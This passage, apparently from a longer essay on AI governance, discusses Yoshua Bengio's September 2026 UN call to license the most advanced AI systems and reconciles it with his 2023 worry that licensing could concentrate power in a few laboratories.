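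Bengio has also called for central rules. In his September 2026 speech to the United Nations, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he asked governments to license the most advanced AI as they license medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. He named concentration of power as a global threat alongside misuse and loss of control. In 2023 he had warned that licensing could leave a few laboratories with too much power. The two positions are compatible if the licensing authority approves several independent laboratories and controls none of them. Licensing only one laboratory would recreate the single point of failure that he designed the network to avoid.
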